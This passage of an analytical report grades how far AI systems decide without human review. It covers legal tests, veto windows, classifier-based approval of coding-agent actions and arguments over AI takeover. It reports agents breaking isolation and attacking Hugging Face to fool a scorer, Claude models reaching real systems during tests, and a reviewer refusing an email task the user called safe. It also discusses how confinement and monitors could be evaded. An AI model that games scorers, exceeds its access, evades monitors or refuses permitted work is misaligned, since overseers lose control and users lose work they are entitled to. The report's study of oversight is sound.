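The Act does not define "meaningful", and a minister can declare by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that particular arrangements do or do not qualify. The agency's legal classification could therefore change even if its officers worked exactly as before.

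The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has proposed a more detailed test. In ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, a person should:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
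- consider the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should do this for every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. Occasional spot checks are not enough because the unchecked decisions get no human involvement. At the agency, the 1,000 claims that officers properly examine might pass, and the other 9,000 would fail.

Under the draft guidance, a payment would be solely automated if nobody looked at it before a 48-hour veto window closed, even though an officer had the power to stop it. But the same Act has a looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Decisions subject to either the veto or the rubber stamp would not meet that definition, so this part of the Act works much like grading by formal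 role.

One of the ICO's examples shows how much the draft still relies on procedure. In it, a clocking-in system reports that an employee is often late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO treats this review as meaningful involvement without mentioning how often the manager decides against a warning.

If a shop decides which payment cards to take and software applies that rule, the ICO considers that a person made the decision. By the same reasoning, a British version of New Zealand's rule on children turning 18 might not involve an automated decision, though a grader would still call each removal unreviewed action.

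The ICO took a more evidence-based approach. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), organisations should monitor for reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, because their decisions may count as solely automated. This is a sensible way to treat the override rate, since the careful office could produce the rulings its officers made before seeing the model's answer, and an office of rubber-stampers could not.

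The new guidance is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still calls the guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". Organisations could benefit from the guidance, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that they apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### California's narrower definition

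California's rules cover technology that uses personal information to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. According to Rijo, businesses must comply from 1 January 2027.

The rules define "substantially replace" as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A November 2024 draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, which would have been close to the SCHUFA test. Under the final version, a loan officer who studies each score and each file can agree with the score every time, and the lender stays outside the rules.

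### The benefits agency under each test

This table assumes that the agency's officers must approve every claim but leave 9,000 unread. "Timing" refers to whether a person has to be involved before the decision takes effect.

| Test | Authority | Competence | Timing | Information | Actual influence | The unread claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Yes | Yes | Implied | Yes | Yes | Solely automated |
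| SCHUFA ruling | No | No | No | No | Yes, of the score on the outcome | The model's verdict is probably a decision in itself |
| Amsterdam ruling on Uber | Not decisive | Not decisive | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the company must explain it | Solely automated |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | No | No | No | No | Yes, as the supplier predicts it | High-risk system, because it profiles people |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No classification, but the agency and its supplier would have duties |
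| UK Act with the ICO's draft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Solely automated |
| UK rule for intelligence services | Yes | No | Implied | No | No | Not entirely automated |
| California | Yes | Yes | Implied | Yes | No | Outside the rules, which cover businesses; a private firm doing the same would be inside them |

None of these tests sets a minimum time for reading a file. An official with 40 seconds per claim might still have the authority, training and documents the ICO wants, so a regulator would have to infer from the workload that she had no time to use them.

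### What a grader can borrow

The legal criteria help explain a bad test result. If officers miss planted errors, a grader can check whether they had the authority to reject claims, understood the model and could see the original files. The ICO's rule against spot checks also supports separate grades for the claims officers read and the claims they don't.

The Uber ruling suggests a stricter treatment of missing evidence. Uber lost when it could not show what its reviewers did, whereas an office that has never tested its reviewers keeps its formal grade, marked "untested". The stricter rule makes sense in court, where leaving the question open would mean that the driver loses his income and has no remedy, but a grader can record the answer as unknown. The court's approach does support requiring reviewers to pass a test before an organisation gets lighter controls for having human approval.

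The law is less helpful when reviewers are qualified and attentive but still wrong. The radiologists misled by bad advice in the mammogram study could see the images and had full authority to disagree, so they would pass most of the tests in the table. The EDPS separates *meaningful* oversight, where a person is actively involved and able to improve decisions, from *effective* oversight, which has a tangible good effect such as preventing harm. Courts and regulators have mostly asked for meaningful oversight. Even the SCHUFA ruling, which depends on actual influence, concerns how often people follow a score rather than how many of its errors they catch.

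The tests also apply to only some decisions. The GDPR and the UK Act protect individuals from decisions based on their personal data, so a bank's trading agent or ExxonMobil's drilling software could act without any review and fall under neither law. The tests also classify a decision only as solely automated or not, so they can't distinguish an office that catches 30 percent of bad proposals from one that catches 95 percent if both qualify as meaningfully involved.

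A grader should therefore record the legal classification beside the integration grade, with the jurisdiction and date, because the legal definitions may change while the office's practice stays the same. If the agency were British, its entry for unread denials might be "Level 5 by role, level 8 by test; probably solely automated under the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026".

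## Grading systems that act without prior human approval

If the benefits agency stopped requiring approval and let the model send letters and payments itself, staff could still delay each decision for 48 hours, watch the model as it worked, check a sample later, or handle only the cases it flagged as difficult. With any of these arrangements, a decision can take effect before anyone has reviewed it, but some protect claimants much better than others.

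### From veto windows to no review

Utah has used several of these arrangements for prescriptions. In a 12-month pilot, the company Doctronic lets an AI system ask patients about their symptoms, other drugs and medical history, then renew a prescription if it judges this appropriate. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they do. The law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, puts the first threshold at 250 renewals for each class of drug, after which physicians check a random sample of about 10 percent.

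Patients the system turns down can talk to a doctor by video. This happened to an Axios reporter whose prescription would normally have been eligible (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). Pharmacists can also see which renewals came from the AI and send any of them to a doctor, which works much like a veto.

The grade therefore changes during the pilot even if the AI stays the same. The AI first acts only with human approval, then without prior approval but with a full check afterwards, and finally with only a partial check afterwards. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah has since approved another pilot, in which an AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, also with three stages of physician review.

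A grader needs different evidence for each arrangement:

| Arrangement | What people do | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Veto window | Stop an action before it goes ahead automatically | How many actions somebody opened before the window closed, and how many planted errors they stopped in time |
| Live monitoring | Watch the system and interrupt it | Who was watching, how quickly they interrupted a planted error, and what it could have done by then |
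| Sampled checks | Examine some actions afterwards | The size of the sample, whether it was random, and whether the checkers can reverse a mistake |
| Exceptions only | Decide the cases the system passes to them | Who defines an exception, and how many planted exceptions the system passed on |
| No review | Respond to complaints, if anything | Records show none of the above |

The veto window is level 6 on the ten-level scale. The other arrangements fall between levels 7 and 9, depending on what the system tells people afterwards, so the level alone does not show which one an office uses. If the agency had a 48-hour window but officers opened only 300 of 10,000 claims before it closed, the other 9,700 effectively had no review.

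Speed matters most for live monitoring. If the benefits model made five payments a second and an officer took two minutes to notice a fault and stop the payments, 600 payments worth about $240,000 would have gone out. Two minutes would be quick enough for an agent drafting a report.

Sampling is better at finding repeated faults than at protecting individuals. With a 10 percent sample, a patient's one wrong renewal has only a one in ten chance of being reviewed. But if the same fault affected 22 renewals, the sample would have about a 90 percent chance of including at least one. Some harms may not be visible in a single record, because each renewal might look correct on its own. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately, warned that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

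The weakness of having people handle only exceptions is that they rely on the system to identify them. A benefits model that misreads a payslip but assigns full confidence to its reading will not refer the claim to an officer.

### How people supervise coding agents

The best data on live monitoring come from coding agents, whose sessions leave detailed records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses records of whole Claude Code sessions and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public interface, which other companies use to build their own agents. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email. Anthropic had Claude read each call in context and judge how risky it was, how independently the agent was acting, and whether a person was involved.

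Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by Claude, ending when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.) On the public interface, 73 percent of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible.

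Anthropic treats the 73 percent as an upper bound. In a manual check, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. However, Anthropic couldn't see any review that customers carried out later, outside its system. It also couldn't reliably separate real work from tests, and many of the riskiest calls were probably tests.

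The 0.8 percent is less reassuring than it sounds because it is a share of tool calls, not tasks. If an agent edits 99 files and then emails the wrong customer, only 1 percent of its calls are irreversible. In this sample, 0.8 percent is still about 8,000 calls.

The comparison between new and experienced users covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. Part of the difference may exist because heavy users work differently from everyone else, rather than because each person changed with experience. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to change the setting.

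### Oversight abandoned, or oversight moved

Anthropic infers that experienced users have changed how they supervise. They let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong, whereas users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt. In Anthropic's view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and rules requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

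Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used Claude to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction from users it rated as experts and about five per instruction from those it rated as novices. More expert users' sessions also succeeded more often, so giving the agent more freedom does not seem to be a sign of carelessness.

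Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that having a person approve each step was never a very good safeguard. Its author often did not understand what Claude Code was asking permission to do, and he grew tired of the requests and gave it blanket permission for many common commands. He thinks limiting what an agent can reach and reviewing its finished work are better safeguards. For example, an agent confined to one folder cannot read his email, and a company can test new code before releasing it. One reader objected that confinement fails if the agent can break out, and that review fails if it can persuade the reviewers. He mostly answers such worries by saying that he doesn't expect AI systems to become that capable, which is a weak basis for a safeguard. His argument does hold up well for ordinary mistakes.

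Anthropic reported automatic approval and interruptions as separate averages, so the people who stopped approving actions may not be the ones who interrupted more. People also interrupted mostly to steer the work. The most common reason in Anthropic's sample was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Neither reason is evidence that a user would notice a dangerous command.

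*From Delegation to Action Approval* reports a survey of 203 developers, 57 percent of whom said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Asked why they intervened, 65 percent said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34 percent said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not report using more safeguards to compensate, and they more often approved actions without looking closely. Only 20 percent of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

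Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were no more careful than others. Of those who knew, 70 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. However, the developers reported their own habits, and approving a familiar, harmless command without much thought is reasonable.

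Oversight of the direction of the work does seem to have moved from approval to interruption, but there is little evidence of the same shift for individual dangerous actions. None of these studies measured how many dangerous actions users interrupted in time, which a grader would need to know. An employer could test this by planting a harmful command in a simulated session with automatic approval on. Until then, a grader can count a session as live monitoring if someone was watching it, but should mark the monitoring as untested. A session that runs overnight while its user sleeps has no live monitoring, even if she interrupts often during the day.

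The agent can also stop and ask. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, which makes it partly a system that refers exceptions to people. But how often it asks depends on the settings as well as the model. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask.

### When another AI gives the approval

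The classifier that reviews actions in auto mode is a second AI model. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. OpenAI had released a similar option for Codex, its coding agent, in April.

According to Anthropic's settings data, many users had already stopped reviewing actions. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting Claude run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed, for example, any Python script, which in practice allows almost anything. 62 percent had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These users often had no review for auto mode to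 replace, but for people who had been reading the prompts, it replaced their own judgement.

Auto mode first applies any rules the user has written about what to allow, block or ask about. It then lets through actions that only read information, and most edits to files in the project folder. The remaining actions generally go to the second model, which receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed action but not Claude's explanations, so that those explanations cannot mislead it. If the second model blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

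In the comparison with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version did somewhat worse on real mistakes, missing 17 percent of 52 cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. It also blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, asking Claude to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic acknowledges that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

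*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's version with 10,000 actions. Codex carries out 9,280 of them inside a sandbox that limits what it can affect, so nobody reviews them. Without the reviewing agent, the other 720 would each have needed a person's approval. The agent approves 713 and rejects seven. Codex finds a safer alternative for four of the seven and asks the user about the other three.

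The reviewer's 99 percent approval rate would look like rubber-stamping in a human, but in a separate test on invented cases, it stopped about 90 percent of actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer would not protect against a model deliberately hiding its aims, which could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check.

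### Better checking and human authority

Actions checked only by a classifier still count as unreviewed when grading integration depth, because no person has examined them. The classifier often reviews them better than a tired person would, but the number of errors a check catches is a measure of safety. Integration depth depends on whose judgement settles the outcome, and replacing even an inattentive person with an excellent classifier moves that judgement further from people.

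Automated review can deny even an attentive user the final say, though its refusals may be sensible. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the guide to the Codex feature, explains that a user can approve a rejected action for one more attempt, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of rejection. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports a similar case from tests of five commercial agents. ChatGPT refused to continue with an email task even though the researchers had told it that the email was safe.

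People can still exercise authority in advance. A Claude Code user can write a rule that certain commands always need her approval, or tell Claude in the conversation not to publish anything until she has looked at it. The written rule is more dependable, because the reviewing model has to reread the conversation each time to find the other instruction, which can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Commands covered by a written rule are human-approved actions and should have their own grade.

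### A rule for grading automated review

A grader should treat an action as unreviewed if only another AI has approved it, regardless of how many errors that AI catches. The grading sheet should then record the catch rate, along with who sets the criteria, who can change them, and whether the reviewer and the actor share a model. The answers for the two coding agents are:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
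|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | Anthropic writes the fixed instructions and default rules; customers can add to the rules or replace them | OpenAI writes the default policy; customers can replace part of it or write their own |
| Who can change them | Anthropic, the customer's administrators and individual developers | OpenAI, the customer's administrators and individual developers |
| Which model reviews | Claude Sonnet 5 by default; if it is unavailable, usually the model doing the work | Another Codex agent, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at launch |

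*Who sets the criteria* shows whose judgement has replaced the reviewer's. If the benefits agency wrote a rule that no denial may go out while a medical letter is missing, its staff set that policy, and the sheet should record it as a human decision. If the agency accepted a supplier's default rules without reading them, the supplier has decided what counts as a bad denial. In both cases, nobody reviews the individual denials.

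*Who can change the criteria* matters because one careless person with that power can weaken the check. In Claude Code, a developer cannot delete a company's rules but, according to Anthropic, can add exceptions that override some of them. A company that wants a firm limit has to use a different kind of rule, which applies before the second model checks the action. Auto mode also ignores criteria stored in the project folder, because downloaded code could otherwise include its own exceptions. A grader should give no credit for a check that the acting system or the staff it serves can relax without anyone else's agreement. The supplier can also change the default rules in an update, so the sheet needs the version and date of the last test.

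*A shared model* makes the catch rate harder to trust, because the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the acting model. The agency should leave the catch rate blank until the planted errors include some that the acting model has made in real work. Two different models from the same company may also share training data and methods, so the sheet should name both models rather than just call the reviewer "independent".

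This rule can give a safer office a worse grade. Suppose the agency replaces its officers' approval, which stops 12 of 100 planted wrongful denials, with a second model that stops 90. Its formal grade for denials would go from level 5 to level 8, although far fewer households would wrongly lose money. Giving the office a better grade for catching errors would obscure that no person had decided the claims, which affects a claimant's legal rights and whether anyone can make an exception for circumstances the rules did not foresee. A manager might still reasonably object that the rule encourages offices to keep a useless approval step. The catch rate should appear next to the grade so that readers can see the improvement.

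The agency might not have to choose between the two. If a faulty update made 600 of its 2,000 monthly denials wrong, a second model with that catch rate would hold back about 540 of the wrong ones. If it also wrongly stopped 5 percent of the 1,400 correct denials, it would hold back another 70. The officers, who have time to review 1,000 claims a month properly, could then decide all 610 from the original files. Those denials would be human-approved, subject to a new test of the officers. The other 1,390 would be unreviewed, and about 60 of them would be wrong.

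## Does integration matter to an AI's strategic advantage?

For a claimant, it matters who decided the claim. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether it also matters to the balance of power between people and AI systems.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes two ways that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in a wide variety of fields, could become dangerously powerful. People could rely on it for more and more decisions until it became too hard to replace, or AGI systems could suddenly become far more numerous or intelligent. The first route consists almost entirely of integration, but the second could happen with hardly any.

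### Capability is enough

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom describes how a system could gain a decisive strategic advantage from a very weak starting position if it far surpassed people at persuasion, hacking and strategy. If its developers confined it, it might persuade them to release it or escape through a flaw in their security, then prepare in secret until nobody could stop it.

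Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization* responds to the objection that one clever machine is no match for billions of people. A company that has trained a model can copy it onto as many computers as it has. By the website's estimate, around 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025. If a future model could take over with a million copies, a million copies would probably be running soon afterwards. The model also wouldn't have to build its own industry, because it could take control of existing computers, industrial machines and DNA-synthesis laboratories and use them to make better ones.

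If this is right, the benefits model's grade hardly matters, because a system that capable could get into the payment database whether or not anyone had given it an account. The argument still depends on people having built the factories and connected them to networks, but not on their having put an AI in charge. Being in charge could still save the system time. Taking over a robot factory might take weeks and attract attention, while a system that already ran the factory could immediately start placing ordinary-looking orders. That could leave people with less warning, even if it didn't change who won.

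### People hand over the keys

*Takeover Not Required*, from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series in which writers speak only for themselves, argues that by the time an AI can threaten humanity, it will probably already be running much of the economy, so it would not have to seize anything. The essay reasons that people connect the best model they can afford to any tool or database that will make money or save lives, and that the most powerful system at any time is the one that does the widest range of tasks best.

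The essay compares two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has reviewers who work out why the AI recommends each trade before carrying it out, while the other carries out the trades without review. Once such AIs reliably beat human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can complete hundreds or thousands more trades a day. Firms with reviewers then lose out to firms without them, even if every manager would have preferred to keep the reviewers.

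Reviewers would also understand less of what they were approving. An advanced AI asked how to cure all cancers might propose a plan that combined seemingly unrelated steps from many fields. The essay compares people reading such a plan to a dog trying to understand where its vet's medicines and instruments come from. Giving reviewers more time per case, which could help the benefits officers, would not help here.

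On this account, integration matters a great deal, but a single organisation can do little about it. If the benefits agency went back to careful approval, the blind investment firm would carry on as before.

### The adviser in charge

Sotala lists several ways a confined AI could come to act autonomously. It could escape. Its developers could release it because they wanted to make money, thought confining it was wrong, or believed it was safe. Someone who was dying or losing a war might release an AI they knew to be dangerous, since a small chance of rescue is better than none. Finally, the AI could stay confined while people do whatever it recommends.

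He draws here on a 1992 paper by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, who were concerned about APACHE, a program that advised doctors in intensive care. As a system earns a reputation for being right, people may begin to act on its advice automatically, and the advice becomes harder for anyone to challenge. Eventually the system may, in effect, make the decisions.

Fear of blame would speed this up. Sotala cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky's observation that officials often follow procedures to the letter because this protects them from blame if something goes wrong. Following an AI's recommendations would protect them even better, and Kentucky's bail judges' behaviour fits this pattern. Sotala also mentions robots that detect snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers have learned to fire wherever the robot points, giving the robot its own gun removes a human step that was already a formality.

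A grader who looked only at formal roles would miss all of this, and the error would be largest where the AI had the best record. Still, people who follow an adviser on routine matters might not follow it on extraordinary ones. Caseworkers who accept 9,000 ordinary verdicts a month would probably balk at a recommendation to send the whole month's budget to one account. Trust earned on small decisions would be dangerous mainly if a system could divide an attempt to gain power into steps that each looked routine.

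### No bid for power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI trying to take it. The paper starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and, less obviously, because these systems need people. In the United States, for example, about 60 percent of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending, which depends largely on those wages, makes up about 70 percent of GDP.

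If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and so would people's influence as consumers. Strikes would lose their force. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Losses in one area would also cause losses in others, because companies that profited from automation could spend the money on lobbying and on persuading the public to support more automation.

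Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people might live well on investments or state payments while making a shrinking share of economic decisions. In their more extreme outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

The benefits agency shows how this could happen on a small scale. Suppose a minister ordered it to deny thousands of valid claims to save money. If the agency relied on 100 caseworkers, they could refuse, strike or tell a newspaper. A model built to apply whatever rules it was given would finish the denials overnight. The minister would still formally be in charge, but caseworkers could no longer obstruct the policy. A grading sheet that lists who can stop each decision would show this loss only if it had included the caseworkers' ability to refuse.

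Retired people are a partial counterexample, since they do little paid work but still have considerable political influence. Votes and property may therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs. But retired people live in societies that depend on other people's labour, so their experience doesn't show what would happen if nearly everyone were in their position.

### The case for safe delegation

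Some critics think people can give authority to AI systems and take it back much as they do with employees. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they expect people to keep under control. They think an organisation would trust a system with important tasks only after it had performed reliably on minor ones. These early tasks would expose a system that was clumsy or took instructions too literally, but perhaps not one that behaved well in order to get more authority.

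In a 2024 paper, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned that competition might force companies, governments and militaries to cut back on checking AI decisions. Timothy B. Lee responds in Understanding AI that banks and healthcare companies could already work much faster with less bureaucracy, but they keep it because a serious mistake would hurt them more than the delay does.

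Most important decisions, he writes, go through a proposal, a review and then execution, which is usually limited by the speed of physical work. An AI might draw perfect blueprints for a factory in five minutes, but construction would still take months or years, so a month of review would add little to the total time. Review also adds information the AI lacked. A chief executive might look at the blueprints and realise that she had left an important goal out of her instructions.

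Lee thinks AI agents are in some ways easier to control than employees. A company can limit what an agent can access, create a separate copy of it for each task, and delete that copy if the work is bad. He accepts that agents can scheme, but says organisations already have ways of limiting the damage from people who pursue their own interests.

MIRI's investment firms and Lee's factory give opposite results largely because review slows them down by such different amounts. Let *r* be the share of its possible output that a firm can still produce with review, and *s* the share of its profits that serious errors would destroy without review. Even if reviewers were free and caught every serious error, the firm would earn more without them whenever

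*s* < 1 − *r*

Suppose the careful investment firm can review 50 trades a day while the blind one makes 1,000. Then *r* is 50/1,000, or 0.05, and dropping review pays unless errors destroy more than 95 percent of profits. If review adds a month to a 24-month factory project, *r* is 24/25, or 0.96, and dropping review pays only if errors destroy less than 4 percent of profits. Competition would therefore lead firms to drop review in fast digital work long before they dropped it in construction.

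Poor review is also much more vulnerable than good review. If reviewers catch only a share *c* of serious errors, the condition becomes

*s* < (1 − *r*) / [1 − *r*(1 − *c*)]

If the factory's reviewers caught 12 percent of errors, the same share of wrongful denials that the benefits officers caught, the factory would be more profitable without the reviewers unless errors destroyed more than about 26 percent of profits. A firm whose reviewers approve decisions in name only therefore has a good commercial reason to stop requiring their approval.

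These figures are averages, so a firm without review might appear to be winning for years before one error ruins it. The benefits agency has no competitors, so the pressure on it would come from its budget. A large enough fine for unreviewed errors can also change the result by raising *s*.

### What the disagreement depends on

Much of the disagreement comes down to four factual questions.

| Question | Integration matters more if | Integration matters less if |
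|---|---|---|
| How large is the gap in capability between AI systems and people? | It is moderate, so existing access could tip the balance | It is too small for a system to exploit its access, or so large that the system needs none |
| How fast does the gap open? | Over years, while organisations keep handing over work | Within weeks, perhaps inside one company |
| Can a system take access that nobody gave it? | Seldom, or only from a good starting point | Easily, from almost anywhere |
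| Can people withdraw authority in practice? | Not without unacceptable disruption | Quickly, and at a bearable cost |

The gradual disempowerment argument depends less than the others on AI systems outwitting people or breaking into anything. It mostly requires that AI does ordinary work better and more cheaply than people, and that people can't or won't reverse the shift to AI.

#### The size of the gap

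For now, limited capability seems to be the main protection against an AI takeover. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means having aims that differ from those their developers intended. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It judged that the claim was probably right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. It also found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

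Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. If their judgement is correct, changing a current system's grade will usually do little to prevent a takeover, because the system could not carry one out at either grade. This inability would offer less protection with each more capable model, but the access people had already given AI systems would remain.

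The judgement fits the view that capability matters most, but it doesn't establish that capability is enough. Even if an AI with little capability is unlikely to gain a strategic advantage, a highly capable one may still need integration to do so.

#### The speed of change

METR also estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further increase. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better AI systems, less than a year away.

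The estimate is uncertain, and outsiders cannot fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

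Progress at twice the old rate is still gradual enough for businesses and governments to keep handing over work to AI, but it makes grades go out of date sooner. If the benefits agency upgraded and retested its model once a year, each new version would represent about two years of progress at the earlier pace.

A much more sudden jump is also possible. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest three causes: a discovery that lets AGI run on far less hardware, AGI systems that design ever-faster hardware, and systems that rapidly improve their own software. If this happened inside an AI company, the model's access to that company's computers would at first matter much more than anything a benefits office had allowed it to do. Lee's case for ordinary management methods is strongest if, as he expects, change is gradual and AI systems never become vastly more capable than the people managing them.

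#### Taking access

AI systems have already gained access that nobody meant to give them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined a July 2026 incident at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another during a security evaluation found a way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to its servers. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work so that they could fool it.

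The incident casts doubt on Lee's proposal, because OpenAI had given each agent its own task and its own confined workspace. The agents cooperated anyway, and reached some goals that none of them would likely have reached alone. A defender could reply that OpenAI had built the confinement badly, since all the agents used a shared internal service, and that other companies can learn from the mistake. Lee expected organisations to learn by trial and error, which is reasonable when failures are small but a poor plan if one of them could be catastrophic.

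Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and other kinds of evaluation, and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

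So AI systems can take access as well as be granted it, but the systems in these incidents already had some to begin with. OpenAI's agents started with the shared service, and Anthropic's models with an accidental internet connection. This supports a middle position, in which a system can turn modest access into much more, but how much it starts with still matters. None of these systems came close to the kind of power Bostrom had in mind, so the incidents can't show whether a far more capable system would need even modest access to begin with.

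The incidents suggest that a list of permissions understates a system's starting position. The benefits model might have permission only to read claims, but if it runs on the same server as the payment software, a single security flaw could let it send money. The sheet should separate what the model is permitted to do from what it could reach if one barrier failed.

#### Taking authority back

MIRI's essay compares shutting down advanced AI with shutting down the internet for three days to prevent a disaster. Engineers could do it, but only if governments and companies that distrust one another agreed that the threat was real. After Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered a two-minute nationwide power cut in his honour. Critics said it would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for a minute.

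Dependence also changes what people count as a loss. If an AI raised the number of lives a hospital saved each week from 100 to 200, removing it would look like killing 100 patients a week, even though saving 100 had recently been normal. People who wanted to remove the AI would have to justify certain deaths now by pointing to a danger that experts still disputed.

Smaller withdrawals are possible. Poland gave up its algorithm for sorting the unemployed and Australia ended Robodebt, each after years of use. But both systems were much simpler than those MIRI's essay is about, and neither could do anything to prevent its own removal.

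Changing from one AI to another is easier still, and the essay itself notes that modern AI can help by converting old data and rebuilding software. A company can therefore usually drop a faulty model, but this doesn't help if the replacement has the same fault. Switching also doesn't reduce gradual disempowerment, because the company needs people no more after the switch than before it.

Going back to human decisions requires people who can still make them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and workers will stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over, which would make reversal harder even before the automation was complete. Suppose the benefits agency had 100 caseworkers who each decided 100 claims a month, then let the model act without review and kept only ten of them. If it had to withdraw the model, those ten could decide 1,000 claims a month, and the backlog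 would grow by 9,000 a month. If hiring and training replacements took six months, the backlog would grow by 54,000 claims.

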